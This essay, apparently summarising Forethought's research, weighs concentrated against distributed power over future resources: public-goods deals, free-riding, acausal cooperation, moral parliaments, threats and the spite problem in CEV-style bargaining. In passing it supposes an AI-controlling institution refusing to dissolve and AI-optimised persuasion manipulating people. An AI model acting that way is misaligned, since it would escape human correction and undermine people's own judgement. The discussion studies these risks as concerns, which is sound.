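All 10 billion people prefer the agreement to acting separately, because it raises each person's utility from 20 + 240 = 260 to 10 + 495 = 505.

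### How many people the deal needs

Setting aside basic goods, suppose a dollar of private spending is worth 1 to the spender and a dollar of the shared good is worth m to each person. If N people each move a dollar from private projects to the shared good, each of them loses 1 and gains mN. The deal is worthwhile when N is at least 1/m.

In the $100 trillion example, m is one in 5 billion, so the deal needs 5 billion people. With 4 billion people, a dollar given up would add only 0.02, and people would keep their private projects. Once the number of people passes the threshold, everyone moves all their private money to the shared good, and each person achieves mN times as much by their own values as before. A million people who value the shared good at a thousandth of their private projects would each achieve a thousand times as much, a gain that hybrid goods seldom offer.

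The deal also doesn't require anyone with a rare and admirable commitment to the shared good. In a large enough group, a person who cares a thousandth as much about the shared good as about private projects contributes as much as someone with that commitment would. Suppose only one person in 10,000 wants the best possible use of resources, and everyone else wants the galaxies for something worthless. If the best possible use has a value of 1, an auction has an expected value of just 0.0001, while a deal to fund a shared good half as valuable as the best one would give 0.5.

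The number of power holders required depends on m, which nobody knows. In its essay on moral diversity, Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely. If so, ten holders have a one-in-six chance of reaching the threshold, a thousand have an even chance, and a million are certain to reach it. Forethought doubts that m is much smaller, partly because such a weak preference would be hard to distinguish from no preference. People with so little in common could also probably find a better deal within a smaller group.

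But the upper limit is less certain in Forethought's paper on moral public goods. According to the paper, it is quite plausible that people value private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio is a few billion. If the ratio is a few billion, a million power holders would be far too few, and only a deal that included much of humanity would work.

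The calculation assumes that the holders want different private things. If 25 people who seize power together all want the same monument, the monument is already their shared good, and they have no reason to give it up for something that outsiders would value too.

### Letting others pay

Suppose one of the 10 billion people breaks the agreement and keeps the $9,900. The shared good shrinks by a ten-billionth, so the cheat loses almost nothing from it. With $400 of basic goods and $9,600 of private projects, the cheat's utility rises from 505 to 755. In this *free-rider problem*, everyone has the same incentive to cheat, but if everyone does, each person's utility falls back to 260.

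Forethought considers several ways to get people to pay for goods that many of them value slightly. Social norms can shame people into paying, but they work best in communities of hundreds or thousands, and they may end up promoting fairly arbitrary goals. Voluntary contracts seemed more promising at first, because advanced AI should make it much easier to arrange deals and enforce promises. In an *assurance contract*, nobody pays unless enough others sign. One irrational person can block a contract that requires every signature, but if it requires only 90%, everyone would prefer to be among the 10% who benefit without paying.

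Forethought models the second kind of contract by assuming that everyone signs with the same probability, set so that nobody would gain by changing their mind. With 1,000 people who value the shared good at 1% of private spending, enough people sign about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it at 0.1%, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at only 0.001%, it almost always fails, even though each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900.

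Other schemes have similar problems. Organisers could promise signers a small payment if the contract fails, but this does little about free riders, who hope it will succeed without them. They could also match people's donations, but somebody has to provide the matching money. Forethought cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato that, for some types of one-off scheme, no voluntary design can guarantee that everyone contributes. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with repeated rounds, which might work better.

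Technology could also create new ways to free-ride. Someone who expects such a contract could alter their own mind to stop caring about the good. The organisers would see that this person was bound to refuse and would leave them out, and the others would pay. But everyone has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, nobody will be left to pay for the good.

A government can avoid most of this by taxing everyone at once. Forethought therefore favours widely distributed power combined with one or a few governments that can tax people to fund what they vote for. Having more voters makes it easier to reach the threshold, but having more independent powers makes payment harder to enforce. A world of millions of sovereign enclaves would have plenty of people for the deal but no way to collect the money, and so would a libertarian order in which each owner has complete control of a few galaxies.

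Taxation looks especially good in the $100 trillion example because everybody wants the same shared good. Real governments also tax people who don't care about what the money buys, and a minority may have to fund the majority's favourite goods while its own go unfunded. Friedman feared that a system in which most people willingly tax themselves to help a few could turn into one in which a majority taxes an unwilling minority for its own benefit. He saw no solution except the restraint and goodwill of the electorate. The danger is greater when the tax is high, and in the example it takes 99% of people's wealth.

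### When a dictator would give more

The $100 trillion example assumes that private spending never has diminishing returns. If it does, spreading wealth among people who can't coordinate reduces funding for the shared good, because each person has a separate set of wants to satisfy first. If utility is √y + 0.1√g, where y is again private spending, Forethought's equations imply that a dictator gives about 1% of all resources to the shared good. A thousand people give about 0.001% if they act separately, but 91% if they have a binding agreement.

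A dictator can give away more than even a well-coordinated crowd if private wants stop completely at some level. Suppose that everyone wants $10 million for private use and no more. A dictator with $100 trillion keeps $10 million and gives away the rest. If the $100 trillion is instead split evenly among 10 million people, each has $10 million. If m is also below one in 10 million, the deal isn't worthwhile and they keep everything.

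This reversal matters only if private wants are large compared with the available resources. If eight billion people share 20 billion galaxies and each wants a whole galaxy for private use, 12 billion remain for the shared good. If each wants only one star system, almost everything remains for the shared good, even with everyone included. The example also assumes that the dictator cares about the shared good.

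Some people may not respond at all to the price of doing good. People who learn that some charities achieve far more per dollar than they had thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. Forethought suggests modelling such a person as a bargain between two sides, one that cares only about private goods and one that cares only about shared goods. If both sides have the same kind of diminishing returns, the person always splits the budget in the same proportions. Someone who gives 5% today would still give 5% as a dictator or as a member of a perfectly coordinated crowd. Neither the number of power holders nor a government able to enforce deals would then change how much goes to shared goods. But if returns level off for the private side and not for the other, the share that goes to shared goods grows with wealth, which favours having a few very rich power holders.

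### Choosing what to fund

If people agreed completely, they wouldn't need these deals because they would already spend their money on the same things, and if they agreed on nothing, they would have nothing to fund together. When they agree partly, they may have several goods to choose from, and they don't always fund the one with the most supporters.

Suppose that one billion of the world's 10 billion people are nationalists for the same country. Each values a dollar spent on private projects at 1, a dollar of national benefit at 0.01, and a dollar of the universal good at 0.0001. A deal among the nationalists gives each of them 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million for every dollar they give up. A deal with everybody gives them 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million, so they choose the national deal. The universal deal has ten times as many contributors, but the nationalists value the national good a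 hundred times as much as the universal good.

Forethought also suggests that adding people can make a narrower deal more attractive, but its example doesn't quite show this. Ten people from ten countries each value their own country's glory at 0.8 and hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) at 0.11. If they all fund hedonium, they get 10 × 0.11 = 1.1 per dollar, slightly more than from private projects. Forethought says that if there were two people from each country, compatriots would pair up to fund national glory. Each pair would get 1.6 per dollar that way, but all twenty would get 2.2 by funding hedonium together. A pair would gain by leaving the hedonium deal only if the others kept paying. Adding people does make the narrower deal more attractive if all ten newcomers come from one country, because its eleven people would get 8.8 per dollar from national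 glory.

People might agree on shared goods that Forethought would consider worthless, such as leaving vast regions of space as nature reserves, or bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively. In both cases, it would rather they spent the money on themselves. Forethought doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. But a deal can make a weak preference the main use of a civilisation's resources, whether it is a wish for retribution or concern for strangers. The content of people's weak moral preferences may therefore matter more than their strength.

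Humans may also agree to fund a mediocre shared good, such as happy societies of the human-like minds they are fond of. Forethought is more hopeful if objective moral facts exist, because many people might then place at least some value on whatever use of resources is truly best.

### Cooperation with distant strangers

A dictator has nobody on Earth with whom to share the burden of providing these goods, but some decision theorists think that beings far outside our reach could share it.

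The argument starts with a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of a person. Each copy gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. On the standard reading of causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter, so each copy should defect. Under evidential decision theory, it also matters what the choice is evidence of. Because the copies think alike, a copy that cooperates has excellent evidence that the other is cooperating too, so each should cooperate.

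*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* applies the same reasoning to the universe as a whole. The universe probably extends far beyond what we could ever reach and may contain enormous numbers of beings who make decisions somewhat as we do. Nguyen and Aldred argue in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024) that if we choose to benefit other value systems as well as our own, this is evidence that many of these beings do the same, even though we never communicate with them.

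A dictator might want copies of himself and care 5 billion times less about the shared good. If he spends a dollar on his copies, he can expect similar beings elsewhere to spend theirs on copies of themselves, which he doesn't care about. If he spends it on the shared good, he can expect them to do the same, and he values that good wherever it exists. His multiplier is the number of beings who decide as he does and want the shared good, divided by the number who decide as he does and want his private project. If the multiplier exceeds 5 billion, he gives up the private project. Forethought thinks it could be greater than 10<sup>30</sup>.

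He would then act like one member of a very large group, even though he shares power with nobody on Earth. He would also have no reason to free-ride, because keeping his dollar would be evidence that the other members were keeping theirs. If this reasoning is right and rulers follow it, concentrating power on Earth reduces funding for shared goods much less than it otherwise would.

The strength of the effect is disputed. Nguyen and Aldred give an example with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share one set of values. Each agent can either take $1 for its own values or cooperate by producing $3 that benefits all million agents equally. Suppose an agent's choice makes each like-minded agent 0.002 more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.001 more likely. Taking the dollar then brings the agent's values about $21 in expectation, mostly from like-minded agents who also take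 theirs. Cooperating brings about $30, mostly from agents with other values. If the increase for agents with other values were 0.0006, cooperating would bring only about $18. The result depends on the ratio between the two increases, which Nguyen and Aldred call highly contested. Forethought's writers disagree about how often beings who reason alike also have the same private aims.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies agents who help each other's different aims, and finds that the gains depend heavily on what the agents believe about one another. In a model with square-root returns, halving the probability an agent assigns to others having different values cuts the gains to roughly a quarter. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly. Agents who can't communicate must also settle on the same compromise, and Treutlein shows that some groups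 may do better by leaving it and cooperating among themselves. A large group of power holders could split up much as nationalists do on Earth.

Rulers would also have to accept the argument. If one person in ten would, a random dictator has a 10% chance of funding the shared good, and in a world of eight billion separate owners about a tenth of them would fund it, so the expected funding is about the same. But a broad public with a government could also fund the good through a tax, which people can vote for without believing anything about distant beings.

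Wei Dai thinks decentralisation might put such opportunities at risk. In a comment on *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, Dai argues that AI-optimised persuasion could replace human debate and so derail philosophical progress, especially in a decentralised and competitive world. People might then miss the chance of *acausal trade*, in which agents who can't communicate reach a deal by simulating each other. *Beyond astronomical waste* (Dai, 2018) discusses opportunities that could be worth far more than all the resources in our universe, such as trading influence here for influence in universes with much greater resources or, if we live in a simulation, escaping into the larger world outside it. Dai thinks a wise enough sole ruler could deliberately create new ways to make moral progress with the help of AI.

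Dai's worry applies most clearly to independent powers that compete. A world government with a billion voters could restrict manipulative AI everywhere, though its politicians would have reasons to use it. A sole ruler could avoid that competition but, as Dai stipulates, would need to care about moral progress. A ruler who preferred flattering advisers could miss the same opportunities, and nobody else would have the resources to pursue them.

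## Pluralism as a hedge against moral error

Every score so far depends on assuming that a particular set of values is correct, but nobody is certain which set is. Committing all the galaxies to one moral view is therefore a bet, and giving power to people who disagree looks like a way to hedge it. This might help because each view, including the right one, would get some resources, because people who argue with each other learn more, or because a divided world is slower to do anything irreversible. These three arguments work under different conditions.

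### Splitting resources between moral views

Suppose someone is 60% confident in moral view A and 40% confident in view B, and a galaxy used as one view recommends has no value under the other. The table gives the expected value of several ways of dividing the galaxies.

| Share for A / share for B | Linear values | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 69 / 31 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
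| 60 / 40 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

If value grows linearly with the number of galaxies, moving a galaxy from A to B replaces a 60% chance of doing good with a 40% chance, so giving every galaxy to A is best. If value grows with the square root of the number of galaxies, the first galaxies given to B add far more than the last ones given to A. The best split is then about 69% to A and 31% to B, though nearby splits do almost as well.

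Someone with linear values could still choose to split because they dislike risk. Backing A has a 40% chance of achieving nothing, while an even split guarantees 0.50. People often accept less money on average in exchange for safety, which can make sense because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. But the numbers here measure value itself, so a person who gives up 0.10 in expected value for the guarantee must think a gamble can be worth less than its average outcome.

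The table is also based on the assumption that the stakes are equal on both views. Suppose that on view A, the worst possible future is nine times as bad as the best is good, while on view B the best and worst are equally far from zero. If we treat the best futures as equally good on both views, backing A has the higher expected value, 0.60 compared with 0.40. If we instead set the distance from worst to best at 1 on both views, the best future is worth 0.1 on A and 0.5 on B. Backing B then has the higher expected value, 0.20 compared with 0.06, even though our confidence in each view hasn't changed.

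Forethought lists these two methods among five, and reports no consensus on which is right or even on whether such comparisons are meaningful. Another method picks a familiar difference, such as one more stubbed toe in the world, and assumes it matters equally on every view. This can give enormous weight to linear views. If the first galaxy has the same value on a linear view as on a view where value levels off after one galaxy, then about 20 billion times as much is at stake on the linear view. Someone only 1% confident in the linear view would then follow it in deciding what to do with nearly everything.

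Diversification also doesn't require more than one power holder. A dictator who is unsure which view is right could divide the galaxies 69/31, whereas a broad public divides them according to how many people hold each view. Suppose 10% of people hold A, 10% hold B, and the rest want things that have no value on either view. With square-root returns, giving everyone an equal share then scores 0.32, compared with 0.72 for the unsure dictator and an expected 0.10 for a ruler picked at random. Sharing power is a crude hedge, and it is useful mainly because most rulers wouldn't hedge on their own.

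### The moral parliament

To justify splitting resources between linear views, a person needs a different rule for acting under moral uncertainty. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops one that Bostrom (2009) had proposed as a rough metaphor. The person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide.

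In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She is 40% confident that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She is 30% confident that pigs matter but clams don't, 10% confident that both matter, and 20% confident that eating pork is always forbidden. If she follows the most likely theory, she eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine. But the delegates for human welfare lose little if she eats curry, while most of the others strongly object to the pie and some to the clams. The parliament would therefore probably settle on curry, though it is few delegates' first choice.

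The delegates bargain as though a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small party can then affect the outcome, so a majority has a reason to make concessions. Once the votes are in, however, the most popular option simply wins, which saves the person from acting on a theory they find wildly unlikely. (Real politicians would soon notice the trick.)

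An advantage of the parliament is that nobody needs to compare stakes across theories. Suppose two equally likely theories disagree about two policies. Each policy scores 10 on the theory that favours it and 1 on the other, and a compromise scores 6 on both. An even lottery between the policies has an expected score of 5.5 on each theory, so all the delegates vote for the compromise. Someone who maximises expected value would also choose it if a point on each theory counts equally. But if a point on the first theory counts three times as much, the policy that theory favours wins by 15.5 to 12. In a parliament, a theory gets no extra delegates for implying that everything is a matter of life and death. Otherwise, a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a human could dominate people's decisions even if they gave it very little credence.

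The parliament makes less difference when the 60/40 split is between linear views. With a lottery, A's delegates have a 60% chance of getting every galaxy, so a guaranteed 60% of the galaxies is worth the same to them. B's delegates are likewise indifferent to a guaranteed 40%. Neither side gains from a deal, so everyone votes for their own view and A takes everything by 60 votes to 40. If returns follow a square root, the guaranteed split is worth 0.77 to A's delegates instead of 0.60, and 0.63 to B's instead of 0.40, so both accept it. On dividing galaxies, this version of the parliament therefore recommends a hedge in much the same cases as expected value does. It would recommend hedging in more cases only if the delegates disliked risk or if each theory had a right to its own share.

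Newberry and Ord's main objection to their own proposal is that the delegates' majority preferences can be circular. With three equally likely theories, two-thirds of the delegates may prefer policy A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A parliament that handles decisions one at a time may then make a series of choices that every theory considers worse than some other series. Deciding everything at once would avoid this, but nobody could work out the answer. Newberry and Ord also admit that specifying the parliament fully may be about as hard as designing an ideal government.

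### Whether people who disagree judge better

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case that disagreement helps people learn. A suppressed opinion may be true or partly true, and people end up repeating even a true opinion without understanding it if nobody challenges it. Mill applied the same reasoning to ways of life. Because people are fallible, he wanted them to be free to live in different ways, so that everyone could see how each turned out.

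Observers learn most from an experiment when they agree on what counts as success. If a community abolishes ageing, its neighbours can see whether its members stay healthy and choose to remain, but it is harder to show that their lives contain more of what matters if the neighbours disagree about what matters. A sole ruler could also set up many experimental societies, but no one else would choose which ones to try or judge the results.

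The best-known formal argument for diversity comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, problem solvers look for the highest point on a ring of 2,000 points with random heights. Each solver has three step lengths, moves whenever one of those steps leads higher, and stops when none does. In a team, each member starts where the last one stopped. Randomly chosen teams did better than teams of the best individual performers. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the test with teams of nine and heights from 1 to 100. The random teams reached an average height of 94.8, and the teams of best performers reached 92.5. The best performers did worse as teams because they relied on nearly the same steps and got stuck in the same places.

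Hong and Page also offered a theorem, but Thompson shows in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that it does little more than restate its assumptions. Hong and Page assume that the best solver sometimes gets stuck, that any number of copies of that solver do no better than one, and that whenever an answer is wrong, some solver in the full collection can improve it. A team that includes every solver must then beat a team of copies. Thompson also reran the simulation with teams whose members were chosen to be as different from each other as possible, and these teams did worse than a typical random team.

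The simulation's result also depends on the kind of problem. Grim and colleagues found that success on one random ring hardly predicts success on another, so the "best" solvers were more lucky than expert. On smoother rings, where neighbouring points have similar heights and skill carries over, teams of top performers won. Random teams won again when solvers had a wider range of step lengths. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication which found that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when.

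For moral questions, the most damaging assumption is that all the solvers agree on which answers are better. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that political philosophers don't usually assume this. In Romaniega's example, the answers a, b, c and d are ordered from worst to best. One solver can get from a to b and from c to d, and another can get from b to c, so together they reach d. But if the second solver ranked the answers in reverse, that solver would undo the first one's progress. Power holders who disagree about values may undo each other's progress in the same way, even if they agree on every fact.

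Research on other kinds of judgement gives mixed evidence on whether larger or more diverse groups do better. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier studies found diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, and less when they solve hard technical problems. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may do worse on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right. Moral questions seem to be of this kind, so eight billion people may not judge them better than a few hundred would.

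How people are grouped may matter as much as how many there are. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated people who differed in ability or in knowledge. Mixing people of different abilities worked best throughout. People with different knowledge did best in the long run when their immediate neighbours knew similar things, because this preserved more kinds of knowledge across the network. If moral traditions behave in the same way, distinct communities that stay in contact could learn more than they would in a single global debate.

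### Equals and champions

Power holders can safely press unwelcome arguments on each other, unlike a sole ruler's flatterers. Forethought estimates that most of the benefit of arguing with equals comes from moving from one holder to somewhere between 10 and 100. A uniform group could get much of this benefit by adding a second group with a different outlook, so a coup by an AI company's staff together with government officials might lead to better reflection than a coup by either alone. The benefit is lost if the holders avoid each other and spend their time with friends and AI systems that agree with them.

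A larger group of power holders brings in *champions*, holders with rare values who develop the best case for them and try to persuade the others. For example, it might be that most people care mainly about conscious experience, and one tradition has noticed a quite different kind of good that they would also want if they knew about it. People without power could make the same case, but they might lack access to the AI needed to develop it, or fear offending the people they depend on.

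A single holder could do the work of all the champions by instructing AI to build the strongest version of every known value system, invent millions of new ones, and search them all for insights. Forethought calls people who would do this *superreflectors* and guesses that they make up between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people, so additional holders help until there are about 10,000. If rates of 1 in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are equally likely, the chance of at least one superreflector is 3% with a sole ruler, 43% with 100 randomly chosen holders, and 91% with 10,000.

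The other power holders must still be willing to listen to what a superreflector finds. One superreflector among 10,000 stubborn people changes only one share in 10,000, whereas a sole ruler who happened to be a superreflector could act on the findings everywhere.

### Keeping mistakes correctable

If people wait to decide how to use the galaxies, they may learn which view is right before they have to choose. This can raise expected value even if values are linear. In the 60/40 example, backing A immediately has an expected value of 0.60. If waiting brings a 25% chance of learning which view is right and otherwise changes nothing, its expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70. Waiting would be worthwhile even if it wasted 14% of all resources.

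A sole ruler could also wait, but Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that decision-makers who expected moral arguments to change their minds might arrange never to hear them, or bind their resources to the original purpose in advance. If one of many power holders does this, only that holder's share is lost, and the others can object before anyone commits the rest.

Some ways of sharing power make moral errors harder to correct. Separate territories ensure that several moral views get resources, but once the owners are secure, nobody can move those resources to the view that turns out to be right. A common government could move them, though it could also impose one mistake everywhere. Forethought imagines a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioweapons but make the future 5% less valuable by reducing moral diversity and increasing authoritarian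 control. If the future would otherwise be worth 1, its expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. On these invented figures, the risk would have to exceed 5% to justify the government.

A government with an expiry date might avoid part of that drawback. MacAskill, in *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, recommends that major new institutions lapse unless their members renew them. His model is Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those came into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. But an expiry date works only if members can enforce it, and an institution that controls the most powerful AI might refuse to dissolve.

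### If persuasion replaces debate

Diversity helps people learn only if good arguments have some advantage over bad ones. MacAskill has argued that concentrated power would remove some sources of moral progress, such as having to defend one's views in public. Dai raised the worry about AI-optimised persuasion in a comment replying to MacAskill's post, arguing that these sources would probably disappear even if power stayed spread out, and that a careful sole ruler could replace them. Dai accepts that decentralised power seems to have helped in the past, but thinks that how debate has produced moral progress is poorly understood and sees no guarantee that decentralised power will keep helping.

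*Risks from AI persuasion* describes one way debate could fail. Ideologies that push their followers to convert others tend to grow, but people pass them on imperfectly and some followers drift away. Highly persuasive AI could prevent both kinds of loss. It would also give people more reason to expose themselves and their children only to material that fits their own ideology, for fear that somebody else's AI would manipulate them. The world could split into isolated ideological groups. Each group's values would still have a share of resources, so the diversification would survive, but the groups would no longer learn from each other.

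Dai's careful ruler would also have to rely on AI for philosophy, which Dai has elsewhere called enormously risky, even if the AI accepts correction. Every argument has counterarguments, which have counterarguments of their own, so AI could produce more philosophy than anyone could read. People would depend on its judgement about which arguments to pursue, and would be tempted to let it draw the conclusions as well. If a sole ruler's AI gets the philosophy wrong, the mistake affects everything. Many power holders might at least make different mistakes, unless their AI advisers all think alike.

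A broad public could also try to protect its debates. MacAskill wants AI advisers that don't flatter people and encourage them to act on their better impulses, at least where the stakes are highest, as in political advice. He also proposes making AI tools for fact-checking, forecasting and deliberation widely available. Voters could demand these advisers and tools through their government, though whoever designed the advisers would strongly influence which impulses counted as better.

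Persuasive AI is a reason to prefer a sole ruler only if the ruler is more likely to create good moral debate than the public is to preserve it. Suppose persuasive AI cuts the public's chance of preserving such debate from 60% to 20%. The ruler would still need a better than 20% chance of both wanting their moral errors corrected and managing to arrange it. The ways people come to power give little reason to expect a ruler who wants to be corrected.

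## When cruel or spiteful values also receive a share

If everyone gets a share of the future's resources, so does anyone who wants to make others suffer. Suppose one person in 1,000 would use resources cruelly. With equal shares, it is practically certain that about a thousandth of all resources would be used cruelly. If one person chosen at random controlled everything, there would be a 1-in-1,000 chance that all resources would be used that way.

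On linear values, the expected harm is the same whether one person rules or many people hold shares. If a galaxy of cruelty is 100 times as bad as a well-used galaxy is good, cruelty lowers expected value by 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 in both cases. Estimates of how common cruel people are vary widely, but the expected harm is equal however common they are, as long as the ruler is a random person and nobody interferes with anybody else's share.

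### What breaks the tie

People who share power can forbid cruelty. If a world government bans torture and prevents 90% of it, the expected harm falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A kind sole ruler could pass the same law, but the expected harm under a sole ruler comes from the chance that the ruler is cruel, in which case nobody can stop the torture.

Others could also offer a cruel holder something in return for stopping. For example, someone who plans to fill their one galaxy with victims might agree to build monuments there instead in exchange for two more galaxies. The others would then give up two galaxies to avoid something as bad as losing 100. This works only if the cruel person is willing to trade, and it gives people a reason to pretend to be cruel.

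Sole rulers may also be crueler than average. If the way people come to power made a ruler ten times as likely as a random person to be cruel, the expected harm under a sole ruler would rise from 0.1 to 1, enough to offset the value of the best feasible future.

Some moral views instead favor a single ruler chosen at random over a shared future. If the value of good things and the harm of bad things level off separately as their amounts grow, the first few cruel galaxies do most of the damage. Cruel values with a thousandth of 20 billion galaxies would control 20 million, so a shared future would contain almost the greatest possible bad as well as almost the greatest possible good, and would be worth about 0. A random ruler would still have a 99.9% chance of producing a future worth nearly 1.

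If the value of good things has a ceiling but the harm of bad things does not, the expected harm is again the same under both arrangements, because each extra galaxy used for cruelty adds as much harm as the last. But kind people need only a few galaxies to get close to the ceiling, so they would give up nearly all the others to prevent cruelty. They can easily spare the resources to police it or to bargain with cruel people to stop it, but their willingness to give up so much also makes them very easy to extort.

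### Threats

A sole ruler has nobody on Earth to threaten, but when many people hold power, each can pressure the others by threatening what they care about.

In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits herself to mistreating large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he thinks the world is worse than it would be without Alice. To make such a threat, Alice only has to want Bob's resources and not mind how she gets them, so there could be many more people willing to make threats than people who enjoy cruelty.

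Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Forethought suggests that people with the correct values may be less willing to threaten others, in which case they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.

If people do carry out threats, the damage depends on the share of resources they use and how bad the results are. Suppose carrying out threats uses 1% of all resources and the rest goes to the best possible uses. If a unit of resources used for threats is as bad as a well-used unit is good, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If that unit is ten times as bad, the future is worth 0.89, and if it is 100 times as bad, the future is worth −0.01, slightly worse than extinction.

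The 1% figure is invented, and nobody has a good estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought note that very little has been published on threats, partly because researchers worry that learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They also say they haven't looked into the subject in any depth.

A common government could punish threats, which is a reason to prefer one independent power to many. But Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. People who expect to gain from threats have a reason to oppose such a system.

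### How much a few threats matter on different moral views

Forethought asks what would happen if carrying out threats used up a small but meaningful fraction of resources. The answer depends on whether value is bounded, meaning it has a ceiling or a floor, and on whether people add up goods and bads together or separately.

Suppose that out of 1,000 galaxies, 990 are good and threats have ruined the other ten. For bounded views, the table uses the curve x/(1 + |x|), where x is a number of galaxies. If goods and bads count together, we subtract the bad galaxies from the good ones and then apply the curve. If they count separately, we apply the curve to each number before subtracting. For linear views, 1,000 good galaxies are worth 1.

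| Moral view | Value of this example | Forethought's view of the chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, counted together, equal weights | 0.999 | Likely |
| Bounded, counted together, bads weigh 100 times as much | −0.91 | Unlikely |
| Bounded above and below, counted separately | 0.09 | Unlikely, with a value of zero at best |
| Goods bounded, bads unbounded, counted separately | −9 | Unlikely, and probably worse than extinction |
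| Linear, equal weights | 0.98 | Uncertain |
| Linear, bads weigh 100 times as much | −0.01 | Unlikely |

The linear view with equal weights scores well here only because the example assumes that all 990 remaining galaxies go to the best use. In practice, other people would want to use most of them for something else. On the other views that score badly, most of the loss in value comes from the threats themselves.

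Forethought thinks that if people could prevent threats, trade would lead to a mostly-great future on all the bounded views, though it is unsure about the linear ones. It concludes that preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, even if doing so has serious drawbacks. The case for many power holders is therefore much weaker if they cannot stop each other from making threats.

### How wanting to hurt people brings bargaining power

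A superintelligence could work out a settlement on people's behalf instead of letting them bargain for themselves. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes one version of this in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. The AI would act on the extrapolated values of everyone alive, but only where most people's values agreed. For example, it might protect everyone from extinction but let them choose their own pizza toppings.

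When people disagree, the AI could use a moral parliament whose delegates represent people instead of moral theories. A few people with strong preferences could then outweigh many with weak ones. Yudkowsky saw this as an advantage because a minority who cared deeply about animals could protect them, as long as most people had little to gain from hurting them.

Thomas Cederborg pointed out that the same rule rewards people who want to hurt others. The delegates bargain as though a lottery will decide, so each person has a small chance of becoming dictator. If one person would use that power to torture everybody else, the others will make concessions to avoid it, and they will concede more if the torture would be worse.

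Suppose 99% of people want the same good future, which is worth 1 to them if it gets all the resources and proportionally less if it gets only some. The other 1% want something else. The table shows what the majority can expect from the lottery, and therefore the most they would give up to avoid it.

| What the 1% would do with everything | Value of the lottery to the 99% | Most that the 99% would give up |
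|---|---|---|
| Something worthless but harmless | 0.99 | 1% of resources |
| Harm ten times as bad as the good future is good | 0.89 | 11% |
| Harm 50 times as bad | 0.49 | 51% |
| Harm 100 times as bad | −0.01 | Everything |

In the last row, the majority would rather let the 1% cover the whole universe with harmless monuments than take its chances in the lottery. In a note added to his page in 2023, Yudkowsky used the same figures and agreed that such a group could "steal the entire future". He stressed that the group must genuinely want to create hell for others and not be bluffing. He credited Cederborg and called the problem "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start negotiations from a lottery. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot it, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to build such an AI.

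The last column gives an upper limit, and what the 1% would get depends on how the parties divide the gains from a deal. Suppose there are 100 people, one of whom wants the harm in the last row but would find a universe of monuments half as good. The lottery gives him a 1% chance of what he most wants, so he would accept a deal only if it gave him at least 2% of all resources for monuments. Nash bargaining gives him about 52% if the other 99 count as one party, but only about 3% if each counts separately. In both cases, he gets more than a harmless person would, and he would get less if he wanted to do less harm. Cederborg's objection therefore holds in both cases, though he gets a large share of the resources only in the first.

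Newberry and Ord's parliament of theories mostly avoids this problem. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an essay that develops the objection further, points out that few people believe in a theory that calls for hurting other theories. But among billions of people, some will certainly want to hurt others.

Ordinary property rights can cause the same problem as a lottery. If the spiteful 1% own 1% of all galaxies and may do anything there, the majority faces the same expected values as in the table. An effective ban on torture would put the 1% in the first row, with no more bargaining power than anyone else. Limits on what people may do with their shares therefore prevent cruelty and stop people from profiting from it.

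### Other ways of combining preferences

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers several replacements for the lottery, including a voting rule under which an option wins if it would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. If 51% of people agree on everything and think it would be quite nice to hurt the other 49%, an AI that followed this rule would hurt them. In ordinary politics, the majority wouldn't risk a civil war for such a weak wish, but an AI with overwhelming power would remove that risk.

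Another approach is to allow only changes that make nobody worse off, but this rule would forbid every option. Among billions of people, any action the AI might take makes somebody worse off by their own standards, and so does doing nothing.

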